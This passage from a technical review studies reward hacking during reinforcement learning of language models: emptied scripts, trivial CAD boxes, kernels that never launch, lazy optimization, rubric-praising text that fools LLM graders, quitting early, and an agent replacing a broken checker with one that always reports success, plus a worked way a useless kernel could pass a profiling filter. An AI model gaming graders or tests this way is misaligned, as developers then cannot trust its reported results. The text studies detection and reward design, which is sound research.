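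The next experiment varied the share of hacks in a smaller warm-up set of 2,000 examples. With 5 percent hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent. With 10 or 20 percent hacks, both models reached 45 to 52 percent. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80 percent in every case, but more slowly with fewer hacks.

Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to the share of hacks, but in a set of fixed size the number of hacks rises with the share. Their two Llama-3.2-3B results better distinguish the effect of share from that of number. Nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 examples produced a hacking rate below 20 percent, while 100 hacks among 2,000 produced about 80 percent. The share therefore seems to matter more than the number. Qwen2.5-3B also hacked far less after the warm-up with 5 percent hacks than after reinforcement learning alone, so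 a mostly honest warm-up may reduce hacking in a model that would otherwise find an exploit on its own.

Shares of this size are plausible, since two of the 50 PowerShell repairs that Zhang and colleagues checked were emptied scripts.

The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A language model looked for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of these hacks rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over the two stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3 percent after SFT to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. Programs that return a fixed answer are trivial, and none of these models had practised writing them in the puzzle task.

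Deducting 0.25 to 0.75 from the reward when a hack was detected brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate below 20 percent, and its success on the real puzzle kept improving. This method depends on the model sometimes succeeding honestly, because the size of the deduction cancels out in a group that contains only hacks and honest failures. Telling the model in the prompt not to modify the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version of this instruction reduced success on the puzzle to zero.

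### Examples that teach the sound of a good answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models to answer open-ended health and science questions. A language model grades each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as a required fact or a step in a derivation, and there is no code to run. In the dataset where the problem appeared, RubricHub Science, every criterion adds credit, so the lowest score is zero.

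They compared two warm-ups, each with a larger teacher model that could see the rubric and a student that could not. For SFT, the teacher wrote complete answers and the student imitated them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer. At each token, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

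$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{student}}}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ the rubric and $y_{<t}$ the student's answer up to token $t$. The student gets feedback on text that it actually produces, including its mistakes. It also learns how the teacher ranks many possible continuations, whereas an SFT example gives only one.

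Both models then went through reinforcement learning, with the rubric score as the reward. After 600 steps, a search for certain words and phrases flagged 75.2 percent of answers from the model that had started with SFT and 1.7 percent from the one that had started with distillation. The flagged phrases mention the rubric or praise the answer's own correctness, length or structure. One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The SFT-trained model described what a derivation would contain and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks. The other model wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

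A phrase search can also flag good answers, so Wang and colleagues regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone. The SFT-trained model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so its flagged answers lost about 0.57 on average. The distilled model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but it could have fallen by at most 0.017 because the regrading covered only flagged answers.

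In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues applied the stricter grading to every answer, used a different grader, and found much smaller gaps. On the same dataset, the 3-billion-parameter students scored 0.682 after reinforcement learning with an SFT warm-up and 0.735 with a distillation warm-up. The 7-billion-parameter students scored 0.815 and 0.829, respectively. These scores may come from earlier checkpoints, since the empty claims became more common as training continued. Wang and colleagues do not report how often a model with no warm-up made such claims, so SFT may have taught the models to make them or only failed to prevent them.

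A claim of this kind would not affect the score from a grader that only runs code. But some of the code rewards described earlier, such as the process score in *DeepPrep* and the second check on Triton kernels, include a language model's judgement, and a model could learn to write text that raises that judge's score.

### Examples that cover too few skills

A model can train on honest examples and still be unable to finish the task. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* compares two warm-ups for Qwen3-8B, both made of recorded command-line sessions. The narrow set has about 13,600 sessions, mostly spent moving around the file system and writing files. Almost none run Python, run tests or install packages. The varied set has about 78,000 sessions and includes all three activities.

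The researchers applied reinforcement learning with either a pass-or-fail reward or a partial one:

$$r = 0.5 \times (\text{share of tests passed}) + 0.5 \times (1 \text{ if all tests passed, otherwise } 0)$$

The partial reward can make stopping early the better choice. An agent that passes six of ten tests and declares the task finished gets a reward of 0.30. If continuing would either complete the task or end with no reward, it raises the expected reward only when the chance of completing the task is above 30 percent. An agent that has never learned to run a program or a test will often have a lower chance than that.

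Reinforcement learning lowered scores on unfamiliar benchmarks only after the narrow warm-up. The agent's outputs also got shorter in that case. After reading its sessions, the researchers concluded that it gained reward mostly by stopping early.

Under the pass-or-fail reward, stopping early earns nothing unless the tests are weak, as many of them were. GPT-5.4 audited the tasks and classified only 10 percent as free of defects and 51 percent as having tests that an agent could pass without solving the task.

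The varied set was also almost six times as large as the narrow one, which could explain part of its advantage. A separate experiment on better tasks controlled for size by training a model on 13,600 random sessions from the varied set. This model performed about as well as the model trained on the narrow set after SFT, but clearly better after reinforcement learning. Variety therefore helped performance at equal size, but the researchers did not repeat the reward-hacking comparison with this control or report how many sessions ended early.

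More skill also does not help when the grader is wrong. In a task from another collection, an agent had to write a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers. The original was broken and reported success in every case the agent tried. The agent noticed this, wrote a program that always reports success, and received the full reward. A correct program would have failed because its output would not have matched the original's.

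### Imitation that ends exploration

Reinforcement learning needs a policy that tries different things. Researchers often track this with token entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. A low average over many positions means that repeated attempts at a task will look much alike. The entropy of operation counts is a separate measure of how evenly a model's programs use different functions.

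Low entropy matters most when success is rare. If a policy tries the right approach in 5 percent of attempts, about a third of groups of eight attempts will include it at least once. If SFT reduces that rate to 0.5 percent, only 4 percent of groups will.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested SFT warm-up on mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They compared reinforcement learning from the original model with reinforcement learning after each of two SFT warm-ups. One warm-up used complete human solutions. The other used only the opening of a human solution, followed by a successful continuation from the model itself.

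| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| SFT on human solutions, then reinforcement learning | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| SFT on openings and own continuations, then reinforcement learning | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with openings in some prompts | 15.5% | 42.5% |

Both warm-ups did worse than no warm-up. After the second, token entropy collapsed and stayed low throughout reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues explain that the policy then produces near-duplicate attempts and rarely finds another line of reasoning. Stopping SFT early did not solve the problem. The model then had high entropy but could not write reliably in either its own style or that of the human solutions.

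Rewarding the model directly for higher entropy did not help either. Entropy rose out of control, and the model solved no more of the hard problems. POPE, the method in the last row of the table, puts a short opening from the human solution in the prompt for half of the training problems. The model continues from the opening but is never trained to reproduce it. What the model learns this way carries over to the same problems without the opening.

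In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse in agents that answer questions about data files by writing Python or SQL. A correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1 depending on its length, a wrong one earns 0, and a wrong answer in the wrong format earns −0.1. They combined imitation and reinforcement learning in a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1 - \gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

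In exploratory runs with a 7-billion-parameter model and no separate warm-up, the weight $\gamma$ determined whether training was stable.

| Weight on imitation | Reward for correct answers during training |
|---|---|
| 0 | fell almost continuously |
| 0.2 | rose unsteadily, then collapsed |
| high throughout | rose briefly, then declined as entropy collapsed |
| high at first, then gradually lowered | stable |

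Both too much and too little imitation destabilized training. In the main experiments, which began with a warm-up, Qiao and colleagues lowered the imitation weight from 0.9 to 0.05. The model averaged 68.1 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 63.4 percent for SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.5 percent for SFT alone.

Neither study measured reward hacking. Low entropy tends to preserve whatever the policy already does, so it does not always encourage hacking. It is harmful when the policy has settled on programs that leave out the difficult operation. In *AutoTriton*, warm-up probably helped because it concentrated the policy on legitimate kernels and made the exploit rare.

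### Which properties of a warm-up matter

Of the remedies, removing hacks from the warm-up examples has the most direct support. Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the warm-up data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The hacking rate stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the real puzzles, more than with any of their other remedies. They had to check each solution exactly, but only once, before training. The result covers only one model, which did not hack without a warm-up. Cleaning the examples may do less for a model like Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its exploit without warm-up examples.

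The evidence that varied training data helps is good for performance but weaker for reward hacking, because the terminal-agent study did not control for dataset size in its analysis of hacking. Qiao and colleagues add some support for variety from experiments with SFT alone. They sampled three solutions to each question and kept the question only if the answers agreed. Training on all the agreeing solutions worked better than training on the one a judge model considered best, though it also used more data. Removing the agreement check hurt results most, so variety did not make up for unreliable answers.

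Examples close to the model's own outputs seem to help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan a series of searches before answering a question. They compared 4,500 warm-up examples from a 3-billion-parameter model with 4,500 from a 72-billion-parameter one. All three student models had higher average accuracy with the small model's examples, by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Reinforcement learning collapsed in multiple runs for two of the three after warm-up on the large model's examples.

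Qian and colleagues attribute this to the students' inability to reproduce the large model's style. But the small model had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, so its examples may also have suited the reward better. In Qu and colleagues' second warm-up, entropy still collapsed even though the model itself wrote most of the reasoning. On-policy distillation goes further, because the student keeps generating new text as it changes. Wang and colleagues measured higher token entropy after on-policy distillation than after SFT, but they caution that entropy alone does not explain the better results.

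The case for a short warm-up is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that longer SFT lowered scores after reinforcement learning for two of three models on health questions held out from training. Qiao and colleagues found that each additional pass through the warm-up data reduced the gain from reinforcement learning, but models that started out better still tended to finish better. The right length probably also depends on the warm-up method, since the models that Wang and colleagues warmed up with distillation kept improving under reinforcement learning even after a long warm-up.

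## Detecting the failure from counts of operations

A policy that starts producing only plain boxes stops calling the functions that drill holes and round edges. Its reward can keep rising while this happens, so the reward alone will not reveal the problem. Operation-usage statistics, which count the operations in the policy's programs, can show the change directly.

### Building the counts

Counting starts with a list of the operations that matter for the task, called a vocabulary. For CAD, it might include extrude (pull a flat outline into a solid), cut, fillet (round an edge), hole and revolve (spin an outline around an axis). For *BenchCAD*, Zhang and colleagues compiled such a list by searching CadQuery scripts for every name between a full stop and an opening bracket, then removing class names, functions that only select part of a shape, and general Python helpers such as `append` and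 `sin`. A modest sample can be enough, as in one older collection where the list stopped growing after 200 of 1,274 scripts.

Searching the text for calls is quick, but it also matches calls inside comments. A parser avoids this by reading the code's structure. Neither method shows how often a call runs, since a `hole` call inside a loop appears once in the text but may drill twelve holes. A developer can count executed operations by making each library function record its name whenever a program calls it.

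Different calls can build the same shape. In CadQuery, code can make a box by calling `box` or by extruding a rectangle. Unless the vocabulary merges such calls, a change in coding style will look like a change in design.

An operation can also run without affecting the result. For example, a hole placed outside the part raises no error and removes no material. A developer can detect this by deleting the operation, rebuilding the part and comparing the two solids. It therefore helps to count separately how many operations a program contains, how many run and how many change the part.

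The count of written operations should cover every program that parses, including those that crash. Programs with hard operations crash more often, so a count from working programs alone understates how often the policy attempts these operations. That count would also rise as the policy became more skilled, even if it attempted them no more often.

Comparing operation counts across checkpoints, using the same tasks and sampling settings, shows when the policy's behavior changed. Comparing its programs with reference programs shows which operations are missing, although the model may not have used them even before the reward was applied. Comparing runs with and without warm-up under the same reward helps separate the effects of the demonstrations from those of the reward, much as *Countdown-Code* did by breaking down hacks by type.

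### The measures

The share of operation $o$ is its count divided by the count of all operations:

$$p_o = \frac{n_o}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Operation shares do not measure how much a program does, so detecting the failure also requires the average program length, counted in operations.

Entropy, defined earlier for tokens, can also measure how evenly a policy uses its operations:

$$H = -\sum_o p_o \log_2 p_o$$

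The entropy $H$ is in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms, but the effective number of operations, $2^H$, is easier to interpret. A policy that uses four operations equally often has an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4. If one operation dominates, the effective number approaches 1. Entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low, and trivial programs contain few operations, so checkpoints should be compared on similar numbers of operations.

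Total variation distance measures how far the policy's shares $p$ are from the reference shares $q$:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o |p_o - q_o|$$

The distance runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the policy and the reference have no operations in common. A distance of 0.3 means that 30 percent of the policy's operations would have to be of a different kind to match the reference shares.

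All these measures pool the programs. Recall compares them task by task:

$$\text{recall}_o = \frac{\text{tasks where both the reference and the policy use } o}{\text{tasks where the reference uses } o}$$

If 20 reference parts have rounded edges and the policy's scripts use fillet on five of them, its recall for fillet is 25 percent.

### An invented CAD run

Suppose a policy is trained first with supervised warm-up, then with a reward equal to the IoU, or −1 if the script fails. The table compares reference programs with the policy's programs for the same held-out parts. A failed script counts as 0 in the average IoU.

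| | Reference | Start of reinforcement learning | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrude | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Cut | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Fillet | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Hole | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Revolve | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Operations per program | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Effective number of operations | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
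| Distance from reference | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Scripts that run | 100% | 70% | 86% | 98% |
| Average IoU | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For the final policy, the four nonzero shares contribute 0.111, 0.216, 0.113 and 0.066 bits to the entropy, or 0.51 in total. The distance is half the sum of 0.42, 0.15, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.05, which is 0.42.

The share of extrusions rises from 0.55 to 0.92, even though the number of extrusions per program falls from about 5 to 2.3. The share rises because the policy has dropped most of the other operations. Fillet, for example, now appears about once in every 20 programs.

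The rise in execution rate from 70 to 98 percent does not by itself show that the policy improved. If the policy had repaired its crashes and kept the same quality, the average IoU over all scripts would have risen from 0.52 to 0.73. It stays flat because the scripts that run now match their parts less well, with an average IoU of 0.53 instead of 0.74. A higher execution rate, fewer kinds of operation in the scripts, and a flat task score together show that the policy has shifted to trivial programs.

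The average reward rises from 0.22 to 0.50 over the same period, entirely because fewer scripts incur the penalty. If the minimum reward were zero, the average reward would equal the average IoU and stay at 0.52. The same drift would then need another explanation, such as normalized updates tending to favour reliable programs, and it would not fit the definition of reward hacking.

### Missing operations in CAD models

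Zhang and colleagues measured recall for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model, after three kinds of supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. One kind used only older collections dominated by extrusions. The other two added *BenchCAD* programs, but one of them left out ten of the 106 families of parts.

| Operation | Reference cases | Older collections only | *BenchCAD*, ten families withheld | *BenchCAD*, all families |
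|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrude | 48 | 100% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Box | 78 | 2.6% | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Hole | 58 | 0% | 82.8% | 93.1% |
| Revolve | 62 | 0% | 54.8% | 93.5% |
| Loft (blend between two outlines) | 18 | 0% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| Fillet | 16 | 0% | 25.0% | 87.5% |
| Programs that run | | 90% | 94% | 99% |

The model trained on older collections wrote programs that ran 90 percent of the time, yet it never used any of the eleven operations that Zhang and colleagues class as advanced. This resembles the end of the invented run, but no reward caused it. The model had imitated programs that seldom or never used these operations. A developer therefore cannot identify reward hacking only by comparing the model's programs with reference programs, and also needs the counts from before reinforcement learning.

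Some of the gap may come from coding style. The same model had a recall of only 2.6 percent for `box`, a basic operation, and it could have built many of those boxes by extruding outlines. A rounded edge is harder to make with other operations, so the zero recall for fillet is better evidence of a missing feature, though it is based on only 16 cases.

Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with a penalty of −1 for parse errors and a reward that gave a fifth of its weight to using a part's essential operations. For the model that had not seen the ten families, the share of its programs that ran when tested on those families rose from 89.8 to 100 percent. Its score for essential operations rose only from 0.305 to 0.339, and IoU rose from 0.397 to 0.464. The policy learned little about how to construct unfamiliar parts, but this is milder than a collapse, because both the shapes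 and the choice of operations improved slightly.

The content of the warm-up mattered far more. The model whose warm-up covered all the families scored 0.983 for essential operations on the same parts before reinforcement learning and 0.989 after.

Operation counts are also a poor measure of how well a shape fits. Zhang and colleagues tested the models from *cadrille* and *CADEvolve*, both trained with a penalty of −10 for invalid scripts. The two models had similar execution rates, 91.2 and 92.7 percent, and similar scores for essential operations, 0.31 and 0.37, but their average IoU was 0.07 and 0.75. The *CADEvolve* model could often approximate a part without the expected operations. The *cadrille* model's low IoU could reflect unfamiliar inputs as much as trivial programs, since neither model had trained on *BenchCAD*.

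### Counting what an agent does

For an agent that builds a part over many steps, the vocabulary can consist of kinds of action. In *DeciCAD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for a model to control CAD software. The model either writes code and shell commands or chooses from a set of CAD actions, such as extruding a named sketch. They trained Qwen3.5-9B in each setting with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. An attempt that produced no usable part got a reward of 0.

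Researchers sorted the agents' behaviour into six categories, including construction, inspection, recovery from an error and repeated steps without progress. They reported events per 100 decisions to make long and short attempts comparable.

| Setting and training | Usable parts | IoU of usable parts | No-progress events per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, after SFT | 60.5% | 0.629 | 18.9 |
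| Code, after GRPO | 65.5% | 0.599 | 30.4 |
| CAD actions, after SFT | 66.5% | 0.663 | 21.8 |
| CAD actions, after GRPO | 73.5% | 0.704 | 8.8 |

The agent that used CAD actions produced more usable parts, which fitted better, and wasted fewer steps. The code-writing agent also produced more usable parts, but they fitted worse on average and its no-progress events became more common.

The lower IoU does not prove that the code-writing agent began to simplify its parts. GRPO raised the number of usable parts from 121 to 131 across the 200 test tasks, and the ten new parts are likely to be harder ones. If the IoU of the original 121 had stayed the same, an average of 0.24 for the new ten would explain the whole decline. Comparing only the tasks that the agent completed both before and after GRPO would distinguish between the two explanations.

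One of Peng and colleagues' illustrations shows a trivial part. The code-writing agent failed to complete this task after SFT. After GRPO, it repeatedly ran and repaired its code and ended with a thin plate that looked nothing like the reference. This was only one task, and the training did not lead the agent to produce plates in general.

The reward also gave the agent little incentive to produce plates. It combined three measures of fit into one score and assigned 0 to any part that scored below 0.15. A part with an IoU of 0.4, an equally poor surface match and the agent's average Chamfer distance would score about 0.13, so its reward would be 0. A simpler explanation for the rise in no-progress events is that the agent had learned to keep trying to repair its code without becoming good at it.

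### Kernels that never run or barely matter

The difference between written and executed operations matters most when a reward requires a certain kind of code. The counts in *AutoTriton* did not reveal when a program declared a kernel but never called it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Dr. Kernel* by recording every Triton kernel that a program launches. Their check found hacks in about 10 percent of the released *AutoTriton* model's outputs on the first level of KernelBench.

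The check runs each program in both of PyTorch's modes, one for training a network and one for using it, and marks the program as incorrect if it launches no Triton kernel in either mode. In one example, the program skipped the real computation in training mode, which was the default, and so appeared very fast.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, after a warm-up on 8,000 examples in which GPT-5 revised its kernels over five turns. Their reward was

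$$R = C + C \cdot \min\left(\frac{T_{\text{PyTorch}}}{T_{\text{program}}},\, 3\right)$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the running time. Incorrect programs therefore got a zero, with no penalty below that. Without the launch check, the 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 50 steps. With it, the share of hacks in the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs on KernelBench level 2 fell from about 20 to 3 percent.

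A program can pass this check and still gain almost no speed. In what Liu and colleagues call lazy optimization, the model writes a working kernel for a minor operation and leaves the slowest operations to PyTorch. They noticed it because the share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 training steps.

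A profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, revealed the cause. In one lazy program, the model's kernel computed a simple sum and took 0.014 percent of the graphics processor's time. In a better program, the model's kernels took 86.15 percent. Both programs would pass as genuine in a check that only counted launched kernels.

Liu and colleagues added this share of the running time, which they call the profiling ratio, to the reward of correct programs:

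$$R_{\text{new}} = R + C \cdot \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose a lazy program runs exactly as fast as PyTorch and a program with useful kernels runs 1.1 times as fast. Their original rewards are 2.0 and 2.1. With profiling ratios like those above, the rewards become about 2.0 and 2.96. Liu and colleagues also discarded every sample with a ratio below 0.3, kept every sample with a ratio above 0.4, and kept a growing fraction of those in between.

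Liu and colleagues first tried correcting for differences between the software that generated the samples and the software that trained the model. This made training more stable but did not raise the share of programs that were at least 1.2 times as fast. Adding the profiling reward and the filter raised that share. The table shows results on KernelBench level 2, where they count any detected hack as incorrect.

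| Model | At least as fast as PyTorch | At least 1.2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoTriton* | 30.6% | 9.2% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, warm-up only | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, full training | 46.0% | 20.0% |
| 14-billion-parameter model, full training | 49.2% | 25.6% |

Lazy optimization probably did not disappear. After full training, the model solved many more tasks, but only 43 percent of the programs that at least matched PyTorch also reached the higher speed, compared with 64 percent after warm-up alone. Some of the rest may be for tasks where little speedup was possible. Liu and colleagues note that convolutions are hard to improve because PyTorch uses a highly optimized library for them, so leaving one in place can be sensible.

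### When falling use is legitimate

A policy may use an operation less often because it no longer needs the operation. *Diversity Over Frequency* tracks the share of attempts in which a visual agent zooms in on part of an image at least once. The agent trained on questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional scenes, with a reward for correct answers and no penalty for zooming. The share fell from about 20 to 2 percent, while the agent's accuracy on a separate benchmark rose to 59.2 percent.

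An agent that never had the zoom tool did almost as well, reaching 58.1 percent. Zooming in was optional in these tasks, but a part with a hole needs some operation that makes the hole. A fall in optional tool use is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than a fall in operations that the specification requires.

The researchers also tried the tool-use bonus from *DeepEyes*. Tool use rose to 100 percent, but accuracy reached only 59.9 percent. The agent zoomed in about three times as often per question, yet the regions it chose for a given question overlapped as much as before. A third version, which got a bonus for varied outputs as measured by token entropy, reached 62.9 percent accuracy even though its tool use fell to about 3 percent.

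On a second held-out benchmark, which tests depth judgement, the accuracy of the agent that gave up its tool fell from 77.6 percent before this training to 76.7 percent after it. The 0.9-point drop is small, but the first benchmark alone would not have shown it. Accuracy fell further, to 74.5 percent, with the tool-use bonus, but rose to 78.8 percent with the entropy bonus.

Coding agents show similar changes. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix software, with a reward of 0 for unsuccessful attempts. By the end, the share of its tool calls made in parallel (several in one turn) had fallen to 1.71 percent, while the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved had risen from 39.4 to 61.5 percent. After further training on attempts with parallel calls, it needed an average of 36.6 steps instead of 53.5 but solved slightly fewer tasks, 59.6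 percent.

An agent may also make fewer calls because it wastes fewer. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes an agent for office tasks that, after training, made 15 percent fewer tool calls per attempt than the original model. Its success rate rose from 63 to 78 percent, and a smaller share of its calls were invalid. In another of the team's runs, the use of parallel calls varied widely while the reward stayed flat, and the reward began to rise only after that behaviour settled. The team therefore inspects a run when behaviour changes but reward does not, and does not intervene automatically.

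### Padded counts and hidden failures

Once operation counts affect the reward, a policy can pad them. A CAD script can drill holes in empty space, and the no-op kernels described earlier run without doing useful work. Recall is also easy to inflate, because a script that uses every operation on every part has perfect recall. Precision, the share of a policy's uses of an operation that also appear in the reference program, would reveal this. For operations that run without effect, the deletion test is a more direct check.

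Measuring time instead of calls does not fully solve the problem, because a slow kernel takes up more of the running time. Suppose a lazy program leaves all the real work to PyTorch, which takes time $T$, and adds a useless kernel that takes time $g$. Under Liu and colleagues' profiling reward, it gets

$$1 + \frac{T}{T+g} + \frac{g}{T+g} = 2$$

whatever the value of $g$. The kernel gains exactly as much from its share of the time as it loses in speed. Slowing the kernel down therefore brings no extra reward, but it can lift the program past the filter. If $g$ is two-thirds of $T$, the profiling ratio is 0.4 and the filter always keeps the program. Liu and colleagues expect the speed term to discourage inefficient code and do not report any programs of this kind. A held-out measure of speed would catch them, since this one would run at 60 percent of PyTorch's speed.

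Averages can also hide the loss of a rare operation, because simple parts can outnumber the parts that need it. In the invented run, revolve makes up 5 percent of the reference operations. A policy that replaced every revolve with an extrusion and changed nothing else would have a distance of only 0.05, the same as the healthy policy's at the start of training, although its recall for revolve would be zero. Pooled shares can also match the reference perfectly while the policy puts fillets on the wrong parts.

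Task scores should also be broken down by difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues divided their part families into three levels of difficulty, Qwen3-VL-32B passed 35.3 percent of the easy tasks, 18.8 percent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. GPT-4o passed 38.8, 47.6 and 40.4 percent. An average would show that GPT-4o did better, but not that Qwen3-VL-32B failed every hard task. Developers training a policy should fix the difficulty groups in advance and compare execution rates, operation counts and task scores within each group. A shift to trivial programs should appear first in the groups where ambitious programs fail most often.

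Peng and colleagues divided each benchmark into seven equal-sized groups according to the complexity of the part and the ambiguity of its description. They scored a missing or invalid part as 0 within each group. Averaging only over usable parts can make a policy look better when it fails on hard tasks and worse when it starts to complete them.

Even a count that passes these checks should be read alongside a sample of programs. Kim and colleagues first searched their agent's attempts for suspicious patterns, such as edits to test files or inspection of earlier versions of the code, and flagged 21.3 percent of attempts. They then used three language models to classify the flagged attempts, and a majority vote confirmed 2.5 percent as attempted hacks, all of which the test setup had blocked. Most of the flagged behaviour had an innocent explanation, so the number of flagged attempts would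 have greatly overstated the problem.

In its audit, the Accio Team looked for attempts with unusually high reward for little work, or with unusual tool use, and then reviewed each one in the context of its task. The team confirmed four hacks among 4,352 attempts, all from the same task, so it attributed them more to defects in the tasks and graders than to a general habit of the model.

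## Changing the reward so that trivial programs do not pay

A developer can also change the score without changing the starting model. In the threshold formula, this means lowering the trivial program's score or raising the ambitious program's score.

### Subtracting the score of a blank page

In *Back2Struct*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to turn pictures of diagrams into SVG, a text format that describes a drawing as shapes, lines and labels. Their first reward was the sum of separate scores for rendering without an error, having about the right length and resembling the original picture. Under this reward, the model converged on short files that rendered but showed almost nothing.

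A nearly empty file always renders, so it received the rendering score. Its image also resembled the original, because diagrams are mostly white. Yan and colleagues do not report how often these files occurred.

Like the bonus for compiling in Baronio and colleagues' kernel experiments, the rendering score had the same effect as an equal penalty for failure. The new reward removes the bonus and subtracts what a blank page would earn:

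$$R = \text{render} \times \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{s - s_{\text{blank}}}{1 - s_{\text{blank}}}\right)$$

Here "render" is 1 if the file renders and 0 otherwise. A separate neural network with frozen weights computes the similarity $s$ between the rendered picture and the original, and $s_{\text{blank}}$ is the similarity between a blank page and the original. The clip keeps the result between 0 and 1.

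Suppose a blank page has a similarity of 0.5, and a real attempt has a similarity of 0.8 when it renders, which happens only 60 percent of the time. The table compares the new reward with a simple sum that weights rendering and similarity at one half each.

| Reward | Blank page | Real attempt, when it renders | Real attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rendering and similarity | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
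| New reward | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Under the summed reward, the real attempt would have to render more than 83 percent of the time to score higher on average than the blank page, whereas under the new reward any chance of rendering is enough. In a group with three crashes and one blank page, the summed reward reinforces the blank page, but the new reward gives all four files 0, so the group produces no update.

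Yan and colleagues compared the two designs on 1,000 held-out diagrams, grouped by the length of the correct file. The table shows average similarity over all diagrams.

| Training | Renders: easy | Medium | Hard | Similarity: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.0% | 45.5% | 27.0% | 0.487 | 0.399 | 0.230 |
| SFT, then summed reward | 74.4% | 59.3% | 40.5% | 0.518 | 0.407 | 0.268 |
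| SFT, then new reward | 84.0% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 0.638 | 0.609 | 0.440 |

On medium diagrams, the summed reward raised the share of files that rendered by 13.8 percentage points but increased average similarity by only 0.009. If failed files count as zero in that average, the average for rendered files fell from 0.88 to 0.69. Some of that fall is natural, because the newly rendered diagrams are probably harder. But if the model had drawn the diagrams it could already render as well as before, the new ones would average only 0.06, which is probably less than a blank page would get. It must therefore have drawn some of the diagrams it could already render worse than before. Under the new reward, the same calculation gives the newly rendered diagrams an average similarity of 0.70.

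These figures are consistent with a drift towards emptier pictures, but they are not a direct count of empty pictures. They also do not separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the render check. The summed version, which Yan and colleagues describe as having no subtraction, also had a length score that the new reward lacks.

The same idea could apply to CAD, where a grader can compute the IoU of the surrounding box for every part. In the earlier example, the box scored 0.3 and the real part 0.9. After subtraction and rescaling, they score 0 and 0.86, and the break-even penalty rises from about 0.11 to 0.59. A penalty of 1 would still favour the box, with an expected reward of −0.02 compared with −0.26 for the real part. Subtraction therefore works best with a reward floor of zero.

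The clip also removes the reward only for the one trivial output the designer had in mind. A stock flowchart with three boxes and two arrows might resemble many diagrams better than a blank page does, and a policy could submit it every time. Another drawback is that a genuine but messy attempt gets 0, the same as a crash, if it resembles the original less than a blank page does.

### Rewarding the intended operations

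In *ConCAD*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B to write a CadQuery script from one picture of a part. They warn that a reward based only on whether the script runs easily drives the policy towards shapes such as a simple cube. Their own reward has three parts:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{con}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{IoU}}$$

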